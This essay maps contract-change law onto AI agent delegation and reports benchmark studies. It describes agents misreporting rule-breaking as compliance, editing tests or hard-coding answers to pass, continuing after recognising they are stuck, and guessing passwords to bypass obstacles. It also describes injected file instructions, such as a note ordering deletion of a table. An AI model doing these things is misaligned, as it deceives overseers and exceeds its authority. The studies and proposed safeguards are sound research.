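A signed directive can make a cardinal change, and so can a long run of casual messages. With AI agents, the casual messages seem the more likely cause. A manager who sends 30 short requests over a weekend may never make a large change, but by Sunday the agent could be doing a job that nobody chose the budget, permissions or tests for. The agent can't use the legal remedy of suing for breach, but the test for a cardinal change still identifies a point at which it should stop and ask the manager to commission a new job.

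### Software and consulting

Private software contracts usually rely more heavily on agreement. In a typical change-control procedure, either side submits a change request, and the contractor assesses its impact on price, schedule and the rest of the system. The contractor continues the original job until both sides sign. The client cannot issue a directive, so it must persuade the contractor or do without the change. This causes fewer problems in software than on a building site, because programmers can often work on something else while the parties talk.

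Federal contracts for services let the client order changes, but the details depend on the kind of work. In the Department of Energy text, the clause for ordinary services lets the contracting official change the description, hours and place of the services. The version for architects, engineers and other professionals covers any change in the services within the contract's scope. It also bars the contractor from providing any service at extra charge without prior written authorisation. For research and development, the official can choose whether to include the clause.

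The safeguard makes a consulting change request fairly simple. Suppose a client hires a consultant to interview 30 customers, then remarks in a meeting that ten more would be interesting. The consultant writes back with the extra fee and a new date for the report, and doesn't start the extra interviews until the client authorises them in writing, so a passing remark can't lead to an unexpected bill.

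For AI agents, I'd-have-to-approve-everything rules would be tiresome, but the professional-services version is much lighter.

It lets the agent accept new instructions without approval unless they would raise the cost above what the delegator has allowed.

### Classifying the archived invoices

How to classify event (b) of the billing example, the message "also move the archived invoices", depends on facts that the message leaves out, as these variations show:

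| Situation | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| The original prompt already included archived invoices | No change |
| The agent estimates $150 and three more hours, and the manager raises the limit to $750 and extends the deadline | Change order |
| The manager writes, "Start on the archived invoices now, and we'll settle the budget when you know how many there are" | Change directive |
| There are 200 invoices, and the job still fits within the limit and the deadline | Minor change |
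| There are 100,000 invoices, and the manager sends only the original message | Constructive change |
| The archive consists of two million scanned pages, which the agent has to read and type in | Probably a cardinal change |

The definition of a minor change needs some adjustment for agents. A builder on a fixed price can absorb the cost of a small task, but every added task slightly raises an agent's token bill. No change would therefore count as minor under a literal reading of A201's test. A more sensible test is whether the work still fits within the spending limit and the deadline.

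With 100,000 invoices, the original message meets both parts of the test for a constructive change, because the manager asked for the work and the first prompt didn't include it. The federal clause would also require the agent to report that it regards the message as a change. A useful reply would give the number of invoices, the likely cost and the new finishing time. The manager could then confirm the request, withdraw it, or say that the invoices were part of the original job.

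The scanned pages are probably a cardinal change because the work is of a different type as well as much larger. Copying records between databases has little in common with reading scans, and the reconciliation test can't detect a misread number. *Marden* suggests another variation, in which a mistake in the manager's instructions corrupts the new system on Sunday and the agent has to move everything again. The finished result would be the same, but the agent would have done the job twice.

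Adding the invoices also affects more than the prompt. The reconciliation test may compare only customer records, and the agent may not have permission to open the archive. A builder's change order lists every drawing it affects. For an agent, the list would include the tests, permissions, spending limit and deadline.

### What can interrupt an agent's task

Tomašev and colleagues give the fullest account of why a delegator might have to change course during a long task. Some triggers come from outside the work. The delegator may alter the specification or cancel the task, an outside service may fail or become more expensive, a more urgent task may need the same resources, or a security system may detect harmful behavior by the agent. Other triggers come from the agent's performance. The agent may work too slowly, exceed its budget or find that it needs a larger one, produce an intermediate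 result that fails a check, or stop responding. Tomašev and colleagues expect budget problems to be frequent because precise estimates are hard in complex settings.

Only the altered specification is clearly the kind of change A201 covers. An agent that needs a bigger budget resembles a contractor asking for a change order, and most of the other triggers are closer to poor performance or termination.

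After a trigger, the delegator diagnoses the cause, decides how urgent it is and chooses a response. The response can range from adjusting a setting to giving part of the task to another agent or dividing up the whole task again. The paper suggests writing some responses into the contract in advance, such as a backup agent that automatically receives the task and the payment if the original agent misses a checkpoint.

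Replacing the worker is much more prominent here than in construction, where a new builder needs weeks to take over a site. A delegator can start a new agent in seconds. But the new agent has to reconstruct what the old one knew, and the paper acknowledges that switching mid-task wastes resources. It also warns that agents could pass a task back and forth, or that one failure could set off a series of reassignments. Its remedies include waiting periods before a task can be reassigned again and higher fees for frequent reassignment.

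Tomašev and colleagues base the choice of response on whether the task's effects can be undone. If a reversible part of the task fails, the system may automatically hand it to another agent. If an irreversible and highly critical task fails, the system must stop it immediately or refer it to a person.

A201 and the federal clause classify changes by agreement, price, time and scope, not by whether they can be undone. A directive works because the parties can correct the price afterwards, even if the contractor has already poured the concrete. An agent's mistake may be impossible to correct at any price. Suppose the manager had written, "move the archived invoices and then delete the archive". The deletion would be a minor change by the usual test because it would take seconds and cost almost nothing, yet it is the step most worth confirming.

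The paper's examples concern failures, but the reasoning seems to apply to new instructions too. An agent could start copying the invoices while the manager considers the budget, since the copies can be removed later. It should wait for explicit confirmation before deleting anything, however small the cost.

### Changes in current agent tools

The simplest way to change an agent's task is to send it a message during the run. Depending on the tool, the agent receives the message between two steps or after finishing its current turn, and the user can also interrupt it. A message can express any of the five kinds of change, but the software does not distinguish between them. Unless the agent asks or the delegator explains, nothing indicates whether a message is a correction or an addition that doubles the job.

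Protocols for communication between agents have a little more structure. Agent2Agent, which Google released in 2025, gives each task a status. One status means that the agent needs more input to continue, and the agent can use it to ask about a change in scope. Neither side can reopen a task after it has ended, so further work becomes a new task, which can share a context with the old one. This resembles signing a second statement of work under the same master agreement, and it would suit a cardinal change. But the protocol doesn't define when a change is large enough to need a new task. The statuses also have no standard place for a revised price or deadline, so the parties must put those in the text of their messages.

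Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents publish events as they work, such as the start of the task, a checkpoint, a warning about resources and the end of the task. An event for a changed specification would be easy to add and would give both sides a date from which the new terms applied.

OpenSpec, an open-source tool for programming with agents, comes closest to a written change order. It stores the current specification separately from proposed changes. Each proposal contains the reason for the change, a list of tasks, and the requirements to add, modify or remove. The developer can review the proposal before the agent writes any code. When the work is finished, the tool merges the new requirements into the specification and archives the proposal, so later readers can see what changed and why.

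The three approaches compare with the contractual kinds as follows:

| | Message during a run | Agent2Agent task | OpenSpec proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change order | Only as conversation | Only as conversation while the task waits | Yes for scope, but without a standard price or deadline |
| Change directive | Yes, if the delegator explains that the budget is still open | Yes, in the text of a message | No separate form |
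| Minor change | Yes, but it looks like any other message | Yes, but it looks like any other message | Possible, though often more paperwork than the change deserves |
| Constructive change | Happens easily | Happens easily | Happens when someone instructs the agent outside the proposal |
| Cardinal change | No marker | A new task, if someone recognises the need | No marker |

The most obvious gaps are price and schedule. A developer can approve an OpenSpec proposal that describes the new requirements perfectly without knowing whether the work will cost $5 or $500. This may not matter for a ten-minute task, but for a weekend's work, the agent could add an estimate to the proposal for the developer to approve along with the requirements.

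A lighter arrangement might be enough for most jobs. The agent could treat a new message as a minor change if the work fits within the existing limit and deadline, the existing tests cover it, and someone can undo it. Otherwise, it would reply with the expected effects, then either wait or carry on with the original job while the delegator decides. The agent would have to judge these conditions itself and could get them wrong, so the delegator would still want a hard spending limit and restricted permissions.

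## Who may change the job, and in what form

A contractor can do extra work at the request of the client's staff and still go unpaid if the person who asked had no authority to change the contract, or if nobody put the change in writing. An AI agent faces the same questions of authority and form when it receives a message that might change its job.

### Actual and apparent authority

Someone who acts for an organisation has actual authority if the organisation has granted it. The grant can be express, as when a company lets its site manager approve changes of up to £5,000, or implied, if the person couldn't do the assigned work without that authority.

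Apparent authority, which English lawyers also call ostensible authority, arises when an organisation's own conduct leads an outsider to believe, reasonably, that someone may act for it. Suppose a company has let its purchasing director sign orders for years, then withdraws that power on Monday without telling suppliers. A supplier who accepts another order from the director on Tuesday can usually hold the company to it. The rule protects outsiders, who can't inspect a company's internal instructions, but it can commit the company to a deal that nobody with real authority wanted.

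### The contracting officer rule

The US government doesn't accept that risk. The rules on contract changes in *FAR Overhaul* allow only contracting officers, the officials with power to make contracts for the government, to modify a contract, and only within the limits of their authority. Other staff must not modify contracts, act as if they can, or encourage a contractor to do work that needs a modification.

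This wording dates from the 2025 rewrite, which agencies have applied through temporary departures from the permanent regulation. In June, the White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first of three batches of proposed rules that would make the rewrite permanent. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office for small businesses, doesn't list Part 43, which covers contract changes, in that batch. The delay matters little because the older text of the FAR contains the same restriction.

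The Federal Circuit's *Navy v Cath-Dr/Balti* (2007) shows how harsh the rule can be. A joint venture, Cath, had agreed to renovate a dental research building at a naval base. Under the contract, only the contracting officer could make changes, but that officer didn't attend the opening conference as planned. There, Navy staff told Cath to send its questions to the project manager and not to do extra work without written notice from the project manager's office. Cath later asked the Navy to document the project manager's authority. The Navy replied that the project manager interpreted the drawings and gave "technical and administrative direction to resolve problems".

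Cath followed this procedure throughout. The project manager signed the answers to its questions and marked some of them as contract requirements. When Cath asked for more money, a contracting officer first found that it deserved payment on 12 claims. But the Navy refused to meet to settle the amounts, and a second decision denied every claim. Once the dispute reached an appeals board, the Navy argued for the first time that the project manager couldn't change the contract.

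The court agreed with the Navy on that point, although it accepted that the Navy had caused some of the confusion. Apparent authority doesn't bind the government, and the contract told Cath to check with the contracting officer before following anyone else's instruction to change the work. The court rejected five of the nine disputed items and upheld one on a separate ground, unexpected site conditions. It sent the other three back to the board to determine whether the contracting officer had ratified the changes, meaning approved them afterwards with knowledge of the material facts.

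Contractors who obey a site inspector run the same risk. Jackson Kelly's *Contractors Beware* describes a case in which government representatives allegedly demanded changes, including a full-time safety manager on site. The appeals board assumed this was true and still refused payment, because the representatives couldn't modify the contract. SmallGovCon's *Government's Engineers Couldn't Modify Contract, Says ASBCA* reports a similar outcome in 2015 for a firm that said it had followed the project engineers' orders while building a concrete flume.

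Under a narrow exception for implied authority, an official can still bind the government if the power to contract is integral to the official's duties, according to Crowell's *Court Of Federal Claims Examines Contracting Authority* (2008). The exception doesn't apply when the contract gives that power exclusively to someone else, as Cath's did.

The rule makes more sense for a government than for most clients. A contractor on a large project deals with dozens of officials, and if each of them could commit public money with a remark, nobody could control the budget. But the rule also lets the government benefit from its own poor organisation, since the Navy got the work its project manager had asked for.

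### Changes only in writing

Many private contracts instead control the form of a change, with a clause that makes changes valid only if they are in writing and signed by both sides. The UK Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018). Rock rented office space in London from MWB and had fallen more than £12,000 behind on its payments. Rock's director phoned MWB's credit controller and proposed a new payment schedule. She took the proposal to her boss, who rejected it, and MWB locked Rock out and sued for the arrears.

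The trial judge found that the credit controller had agreed to the new schedule during the call and had ostensible authority to do so. Rock still lost because nobody had signed anything.

Lord Sumption, writing for four of the five judges, saw no reason why two companies couldn't bind themselves with a clause requiring later changes to take a set form, since nearly every contract restricts what its parties may do afterwards. He gave three commercial reasons for such clauses: they stop people from undermining a written agreement with claims about conversations, prevent disputes over exactly what was agreed, and help companies enforce their own rules about who may approve a change.

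American courts have traditionally taken the opposite view. The judgment gives the example of a New York decision from 1919, in which Judge Cardozo wrote, "The prohibition of oral waiver, may itself be waived". On this reasoning, parties who can make a contract can also undo any part of it, including the clause that requires changes to be in writing. If they agree on a change aloud and carry it out, their conduct shows that they have dropped the clause. The Uniform Commercial Code modifies this rule for sales of goods by giving writing-only clauses conditional effect.

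Cardozo's rule gives effect to what the parties most recently wanted, and it stops a client from accepting extra work and then relying on the clause to avoid paying for it. Its weakness is that it infers from the parties' conduct that they meant to drop the clause. As Lord Sumption observed, people who agree to something by telephone have more often forgotten the clause than decided to abandon it. The American rule also gives a company little protection against an employee's casual promise, and that protection is one of the main reasons to include the clause.

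### A hurried instruction

The choice between the rules matters most when someone has already acted. Suppose a storm is approaching a half-finished office on a Friday evening. The owner, who has full authority, tells the builder, "Get a temporary roof on tonight. We'll pay for it and do the paperwork on Monday." The builder spends £9,000 on the roof. On Monday the owner refuses to pay, because the contract requires signed changes.

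Under Cardozo's rule, the builder can recover the money by proving the conversation. Under Lord Sumption's, the conversation didn't change the contract, so the builder has to argue estoppel, which can prevent people from going back on what they led others to rely on. The builder would need to show words or conduct that clearly represented the change as valid despite its informality, and something beyond the promise itself. The finished roof and the owner's remark about paperwork are useful evidence. If the owner had said only "Get a roof on tonight," the builder would have a weaker case.

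Lord Briggs, the fifth judge, would have allowed the parties to drop a writing-only clause orally, but only if they did so expressly or the facts made that conclusion strictly necessary. He gave the example of a change that has to take effect before anyone could write it down, which fits the roof case well. This seems the best of the three approaches for people, because it keeps the clause in force for ordinary conversations and protects a contractor who had no time to get a signature.

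In urgent cases, US federal procurement rules relax the form of a change but not who may make it. *FAR Overhaul* lets a contracting officer send an urgent change electronically without the standard form if the message contains substantially the same information and the officer acts immediately to issue the form. An urgent message from a project manager would still not change the contract by itself.

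### Who instructs an agent

An AI agent receives instructions from more sources than a builder does, and they all arrive as text. The tool's developer writes standing instructions, the manager sends messages, and colleagues may write in the same chat. Other agents pass on requests, and the files and web pages the agent reads may contain sentences that look like instructions.

Access to a system doesn't determine who may order what. The agent in the billing example can presumably delete the old table because it has a login to the old system. Computers generally check whether an account may perform an action, not whether the action serves the job for which someone granted the access. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) makes the related point that the process, the unit in which an operating system runs programs, includes no concept of authority tied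 to goals.

A sensible division of authority for the billing job might look like this:

| Source of the instruction | Closest equivalent on a building site | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standing instructions | The master agreement | The limits on every job |
| The manager's messages | An order from the contracting officer | This job, within those limits |
| A colleague in the same chat | A remark from a site inspector | Nothing until the manager approves |
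| Another agent | A message passed on by another contractor | Only what the manager has delegated to that agent |
| Text in a file or on a web page | A note pinned to a wall | Nothing |

AI companies train models to apply a ranking of this kind. OpenAI's has five levels (root, system, developer, user and guideline), according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) puts the platform's rules first, followed by the developer's prompt, each user's settings, the user's message, and finally data and tool output. The model should follow both instructions when they are compatible and the higher-ranked one when they conflict.

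That last rule causes a problem in event (c) of the billing example, where the agent finds a note in an imported file with an instruction to delete the old table. The manager's prompt doesn't mention deleting anything, so the note doesn't contradict it, and an agent that only compared ranks could follow both. The contracting officer rule handles this better because it gives the project manager no power to change the contract, even if the change is compatible with it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) treats text from tools the same way. Such text can supply information for the user's task, but it can't authorise new instructions.

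The note may still be worth reporting. Perhaps a colleague wrote it because the company's privacy policy requires the deletion. The agent should do what Cath's contract required and ask the person with authority before acting.

In event (b), the manager's message about the archived invoices adds to the first prompt without contradicting it. The manager clearly has authority over the job, so ranking supports doing the work. But ranking doesn't settle whether the manager can also spend more. If the finance director set the $600 limit, the manager can add the invoices only if the whole job stays below it. The agent needs to know who controls each term, which it can't learn from a single ranking of people.

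### How well models rank instructions

Current models follow these rankings unevenly. McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, models followed the developer's instruction in 84.6% of cases where a user's request contradicted it. They kept to the user's task in 69.6% of cases where text returned by a tool contained a conflicting instruction. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

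Even at the top score of 97.8%, an agent that met 20 unrelated conflicts during a long job would handle all of them correctly only about 64% of the time. Most files contain no instructions to the agent, so one weekend's work may involve far fewer than 20. More encouragingly for the old table, several models resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions more reliably than instructions to change the language or facts of an answer. However, each test had only one message from the user, so the results don't cover a manager who revises the job halfway through.

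Models do worse when instructions have more ranks of authority. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. None of the tasks included disguised or hostile instructions, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed only 42.7% of them. On programming tasks, each model's accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points from the simplest arrangement to the most complex. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored about 8 points lower when the researchers expressed the same ranking in a different format.

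These scores understate how often the models resolved a single conflict, because a model passed a task only if it satisfied every winning instruction, and there were usually several. The researchers also ranked the instructions at random, and the instructions often concerned trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code, so common sense didn't help. Choosing between a manager's instruction and an anonymous note should be easier. The tests used models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

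Some models may not favour the developer over the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the developer's channel, some favoured the user's, and for others the channel made no difference. Within the Gemma-4 family, the developer's channel carried more weight in larger models.

A delegator therefore shouldn't rely on the ranking alone when a mistake would be serious. Software outside the model can check who sent an instruction and block the action if the sender lacks authority.

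### Signed mandates

The clearest attempt at such a check comes from purchases made by agents. If an agent orders a $400 chair, the shop needs to know that the customer authorised the order. The shop has not dealt with the agent before and can't safely rely on its appearance of authority.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to deal with this. It uses digitally signed records called mandates. The customer's device signs each mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder approved that exact text. If someone later changes the price in the record, the check fails.

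In the protocol's first version, a customer who is present signs a cart mandate, which lists the items and the price. A customer who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as "a grey office chair for under $400, before Friday". The agent can then buy without asking again, and the shop has evidence of what the customer allowed. If the customer later decides to spend $500, the agent needs a new mandate.

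A mandate therefore combines the contracting officer rule with a writing-only clause, and software can apply both before a payment goes through. Cath, by contrast, learned that its instructions were invalid only after it had done the work. But a signature proves only that someone approved the words. The customer may not have read them, and signing a request for "a good office chair" doesn't supply the missing details.

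The idea can also be used outside shopping. The billing manager could sign a mandate that lets the agent copy customer records until Sunday night and spend up to $600, and the old system could reject any deletion without a separate signed approval naming the table. The note in the file would then be harmless even if it completely misled the agent.

### When a chat message is enough

A chat message is already in writing, so a delegator and an agent will rarely dispute what someone wrote. They are more likely to lose track of which messages changed the job. After 60 messages, the original specification may no longer describe what anyone wants.

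An authorised person can make a minor change by chat message, without a form. The agent can start work, enter the change in the specification with its date and source, and show the manager the new wording. If a change is larger or irreversible, or widens the agent's access, the manager should approve the exact amendment first. For expensive changes, *FAR Overhaul* has a useful rule that the parties should at least negotiate a ceiling, where practical, if there isn't time to agree a price.

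Requiring a form for every change would lose much of the benefit of delegation. The manager couldn't correct a date format without stopping to approve a document, and work might stop overnight while the agent waited for an answer. People would also stop reading what they approve. Lord Briggs noted that the staff who run a contract from day to day often change it without knowing that it has a clause requiring changes to be in writing. Managers who click through 40 approvals in a weekend would know about the rule, but their signatures would be weak evidence that they had considered each change.

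For the few changes that do need approval, an exception for conduct is less necessary for agents than for builders. The builder who put up the temporary roof loses £9,000 if the change is invalid, but an agent has no money at stake, although a company that sells its work could still lose some. The delegator can therefore apply the strict rule without cheating the worker, and a manager who once let an unapproved deletion pass hasn't waived approval for the next one. The strict rule does delay the delegator's work, because the agent leaves some of it undone while it waits for approval.

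An instruction to stop should need almost no formality. If a colleague writes, "You're locking the payroll system", the agent should pause and ask the manager, even though the colleague has no authority to add an invoice to the job. A mistaken pause may delay the work by an hour, or occasionally past a deadline, but the manager can usually end it with one message.

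## The duty to report problems while the work is under way

Some changes start with a discovery, such as rock where the drawings show soil, rather than an instruction. Most large contracts then require the contractor to report formally, within a set time, that the discovery will affect the scope, price or schedule. This report is called notice.

Notice differs from a request for information, in which the contractor asks what the documents mean, and from a claim, in which it demands extra money or time. One problem can lead to all three. In the billing example, "Which currency should the new system use?" is a request for information, "3,000 records hold two currencies, so the job may run late" is notice, and "I need another $100" is a claim. A manager who receives only the question may not realise that Monday's bills depend on the answer.

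### Concealed conditions and informal orders

Under A201, the AIA's general conditions, a contractor who finds a concealed condition, such as an old foundation under the site, must report it before disturbing it and no later than 14 days after first seeing it. The limit was 21 days until the 2017 edition, according to NCBarBlog's *Top 10 Changes to the AIA A201*. Reporting the condition before disturbing it matters as much as meeting the deadline, because an architect can't measure a foundation or suggest building around it once the contractor has removed it.

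A dispute over money requires a separate notice of claim within 21 days. National Law Review's *Notice Requirements Under the Revised A201 General Conditions Document* (2017) notes that this notice must be sent by certified or registered mail or by courier, so an email isn't enough. Even ordinary notices can be emailed only if the agreement provides for it.

A201 is stricter about supposedly minor changes. A contractor who expects one to add cost or delay must give notice and hold off on the change. Before 2017, the contractor had to go ahead even if it disputed the effect on cost or schedule. National Law Review warns that the new duty to hold off could seriously delay projects, although the owner can presumably order the change to proceed by issuing a change directive.

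The changes clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets no deadline for reporting an informal order, but the contractor can't recover costs incurred more than 20 days before it gives notice. If an official's remark adds $1,000 a day to the job and the contractor gives notice after 50 days, it loses the first 30 days' costs, or $30,000. After giving notice, the contractor has 30 days to state the general nature and amount of its claim, and it can't bring a claim after final payment. The 20-day limit doesn't apply if the government's own specifications were defective, so a contractor in Spearin's position could still recover the reasonable cost of trying to follow them.

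### Early warnings and compensation events

The NEC4 Engineering and Construction Contract, a British standard form, separates warning about a problem from getting paid for it. The contractor and the client's project manager must each give an early warning when they become aware of something that could raise the price, delay completion or make the finished works perform worse. Campbell and Gerrard (2025), in *NEC101*, an NEC training session, advise giving notice if in doubt. They add that it's too late to warn about something that has already happened, though its consequences may still deserve a warning. For example, if a supplier has gone bankrupt, the contractor can still warn about the delay while it finds another.

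The project manager enters the warning in a register. Either side can call a meeting, where everyone present has to propose and consider solutions. The project manager then has a week to issue the revised register.

Payment depends on a compensation event, one of 21 listed events that may entitle the contractor to more money or time. They include changes to the scope and unexpected ground conditions. Under the procedure described in NEC's *Compensation events*, a contractor who doesn't report an event within eight weeks gets no extra money or time, even if the event would have qualified. Once the contractor reports it, the project manager has a week to decide whether it qualifies. If the project manager doesn't answer, they can end up accepting the event by default. After the decision, the contractor has three weeks to quote a price and a delay.

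Under clause 61.3, the eight weeks run from when the contractor becomes aware that the event has occurred, according to Rimkus' *NEC Contracts*, a consultancy's guide. Construction Management's *Take notice of key differences in NEC3 contracts* gives the same starting point for the previous edition and notes an exception for events that the project manager should have notified, such as the project manager's own instruction to change the work. NEC's introduction simplifies the contract by counting from when the event occurs.

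An early warning doesn't count as notice of a compensation event, even if both concern the same problem. Each notification also has to be sent separately from other messages. NEC explains that this keeps people from overlooking something important.

The penalty for a missed early warning is milder than the eight-week bar. CECA, a trade association of civil engineering contractors, explains in *Early Warnings and Liability for Not Notifying* (2021) that the contractor still gets paid, but only as much as if it had given the warning. Suppose a contractor sees signs of soft ground in March, when the client could still move a wall for £10,000. The contractor doesn't mention them until May, after pouring the foundations, and the repair costs £40,000. If the ground is the client's risk, the client pays £10,000.

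### Why contractors report problems

These rules rest on an argument about incentives:

1. The contractor usually sees a problem before the client does, because it is doing the work.
2. The contract makes a timely report a condition of full payment for dealing with the problem.
3. The payment is worth more to the contractor than the trouble of reporting.
4. So the contractor reports the problem promptly.

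The argument works best for problems that are the client's risk. Nobody pays a contractor extra for its own mistakes, so it has little to gain by reporting them. NEC4's duty to warn covers those mistakes too, but reducing the payment for a compensation event has no effect when there is no such event. Where the client reimburses costs, the project manager may be able to disallow some of them. If a deadline starts only when the contractor becomes aware of a problem, the contractor can also benefit from not looking closely. NEC4 partly corrects this with a test of whether an experienced contractor would have given a warning.

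Even where the incentive works, it can produce too many reports. Giving notice takes little effort and failing to give it can forfeit the whole claim, so a cautious contractor reports everything. Some contractors also exaggerate the forecast cost of compensation events, either deliberately or because they misunderstand the contract, as Fenwick Elliott's *Forecast or fantasy* discusses. GMH Planning's *NEC Guidance Notes* say that too many projects have treated early warnings as a commercial process, or as compensation events under another name. A project manager who expects a bill after every warning will probably defend the budget instead of looking for a solution.

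Without a deadline, a contractor can also save up its claims until the end of the project, when the client can no longer plan for them. CECA's *Notifying early warnings and notifying compensation events* (2022) says the eight-week limit is meant to prevent this. But the limit alone would still let a contractor wait seven weeks, until the cheap solution was no longer available.

In the harshest case, a contractor can lose a valid claim by giving notice a day late, and the client gets the extra work without paying for it. CECA represents contractors, but it doesn't consider eight weeks onerous, because the notice only has to describe the risk and explain why it is a compensation event. Fourteen days is harder to meet when the site supervisor who finds the old foundation has never read A201.

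NEC4's rule on missed warnings looks like the best of these designs, because the contractor loses roughly what its failure to warn cost the client. It is harder to apply than a fixed deadline, though, because someone has to estimate what the client would have done if warned.

### An agent has no payment to lose

An AI agent is even more likely than a builder to see the problem first, since its manager may be asleep. But the agent loses no money by staying silent, so the rest of the argument fails for agents.

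Training may discourage agents from reporting problems. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents persist with impossible tasks because their training rewards completing them. An agent that stops to report a problem hasn't completed the task. Delegators also can't count on agents to report their own misconduct. When models broke a rule in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), some usually disclosed it, while others often reported that they had complied.

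An agent's equivalent of a contractor's over-claiming is asking too many questions, which takes up the manager's time and attention. A strict deadline for reports makes no sense for an agent, because a manager who refused to read a late report would hurt only the firm. Something other than payment therefore has to make the agent report problems.

### How often agents raise problems

The largest study of real use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to ask for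 missing passwords or access (12%). People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements.

These figures show that an agent can raise questions without any financial incentive. Anthropic trains Claude to do so. The figures don't show how often Claude should have asked and didn't, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also did the classification, and the company's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying sessions for privacy reasons. Most of the work was short, with the median turn lasting about 45 seconds from when Claude started working until it stopped.

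Benchmarks can measure missed questions because their designers know what is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or confused essential information in 300 database and programming tasks. Each task had three to five such gaps, which generally became apparent only during the work. Agents could question a simulated person, who answered only if a question concerned one of the gaps. This table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps it asked about:

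| Model | Database: full information | Database: had to ask | Database: gaps asked about | Programming: full information | Programming: had to ask | Programming: gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

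The completion rates understate the models' judgement, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and one that resolved three out of four still failed. Still, every model asked about fewer than 40% of the gaps in the programming tasks. Many of the questions were also irrelevant. Claude's were relevant 54% of the time on database tasks and 26% on programming tasks.

Another test by Trinh and colleagues shows why checking the instructions beforehand can't replace a duty to report during the work. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it saw just the task description.

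Agents sometimes recognise a problem but carry on anyway. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted the work. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. They gave eight models programming repairs and then introduced obstacles, such as a folder the agent couldn't write to. Some of these obstacles couldn't be overcome without outside help. In 98.6% of the runs with such obstacles, the agent collected enough evidence to establish that it needed help, on average by about the eighth step. It then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued until they had used all 80 steps. The agents could have ended the run at any time by submitting their work as unverified.

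### When a report is still useful

An agent that asks for missing information late in a task can gain almost nothing from the answer. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in more than 6,000 runs. In one set of short office and research tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded 40% of the time, given three attempts. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but supplying it halfway through raised it only to 44%. Supplying missing details about inputs, such as which data source to use, made less difference but still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

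The pattern was weaker elsewhere. In programming tasks, learning the goal nine-tenths of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%, so a late report can still help. In 300 sessions where three older models could decide for themselves whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, typically around halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Newer models still often fail when a task changes partway through. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saved agents' work partway through programming tasks and continued it both with and without a relevant change. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 17 systems, succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. When the change revealed a hidden constraint or fact, 13 systems scored zero on the main measure, which generally required success both with and without the change.

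In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) added and clarified requirements during 61 tasks. The best of 12 models completed 72% of them. But when a stage failed, the models repaired it within two corrections only 15% of the time. Both studies measure whether agents adapt to changes, not whether they report them. The results do make early reports more valuable, since an agent that has built on a wrong assumption often can't repair the work later.

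### What makes agents report more

Giving agents a specific way to report a problem helps a good deal. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a tool for handing a task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that used up their allotted steps fell from 34% to 7%. Unsafe attempts to get around an obstacle, such as guessing passwords, fell from 3.9% of runs to 0.7%. The tool also led to some over-reporting, including ten runs in which the agent gave up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts.

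Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a reporting channel and a written policy against cheating, separately and together. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with defective tests, and could cheat by editing the tests or writing in the expected answers. They cheated in 23.6% of runs with neither measure, 15.0% with the channel, 9.7% with the policy, and 5.3% with both. One extra sentence in the prompt reduced cheating only to 16.9%. Using both measures didn't noticeably reduce the number of problems solved, and 99.4% of the reports identified a real defect. But nine problems is a small sample, and Gomez used only models that had already shown a tendency to cheat.

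Training can also give an agent an incentive to report problems. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. A further reward at the end depended on the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database work also helped with programming. These rewards are the closest equivalent to a contractor's payment for notice. The penalty also discourages asking too many questions, which notice clauses do little to prevent.

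If an agent still doesn't report problems, separate software can watch for signs of trouble. One model in the study by Chen, Zhao and colleagues rarely used the tool, so they tested a monitor that reminded the model to review the situation after a series of errors that suggested trouble. With the monitor, the model handed over 43% of blocked tasks, up from 16%.

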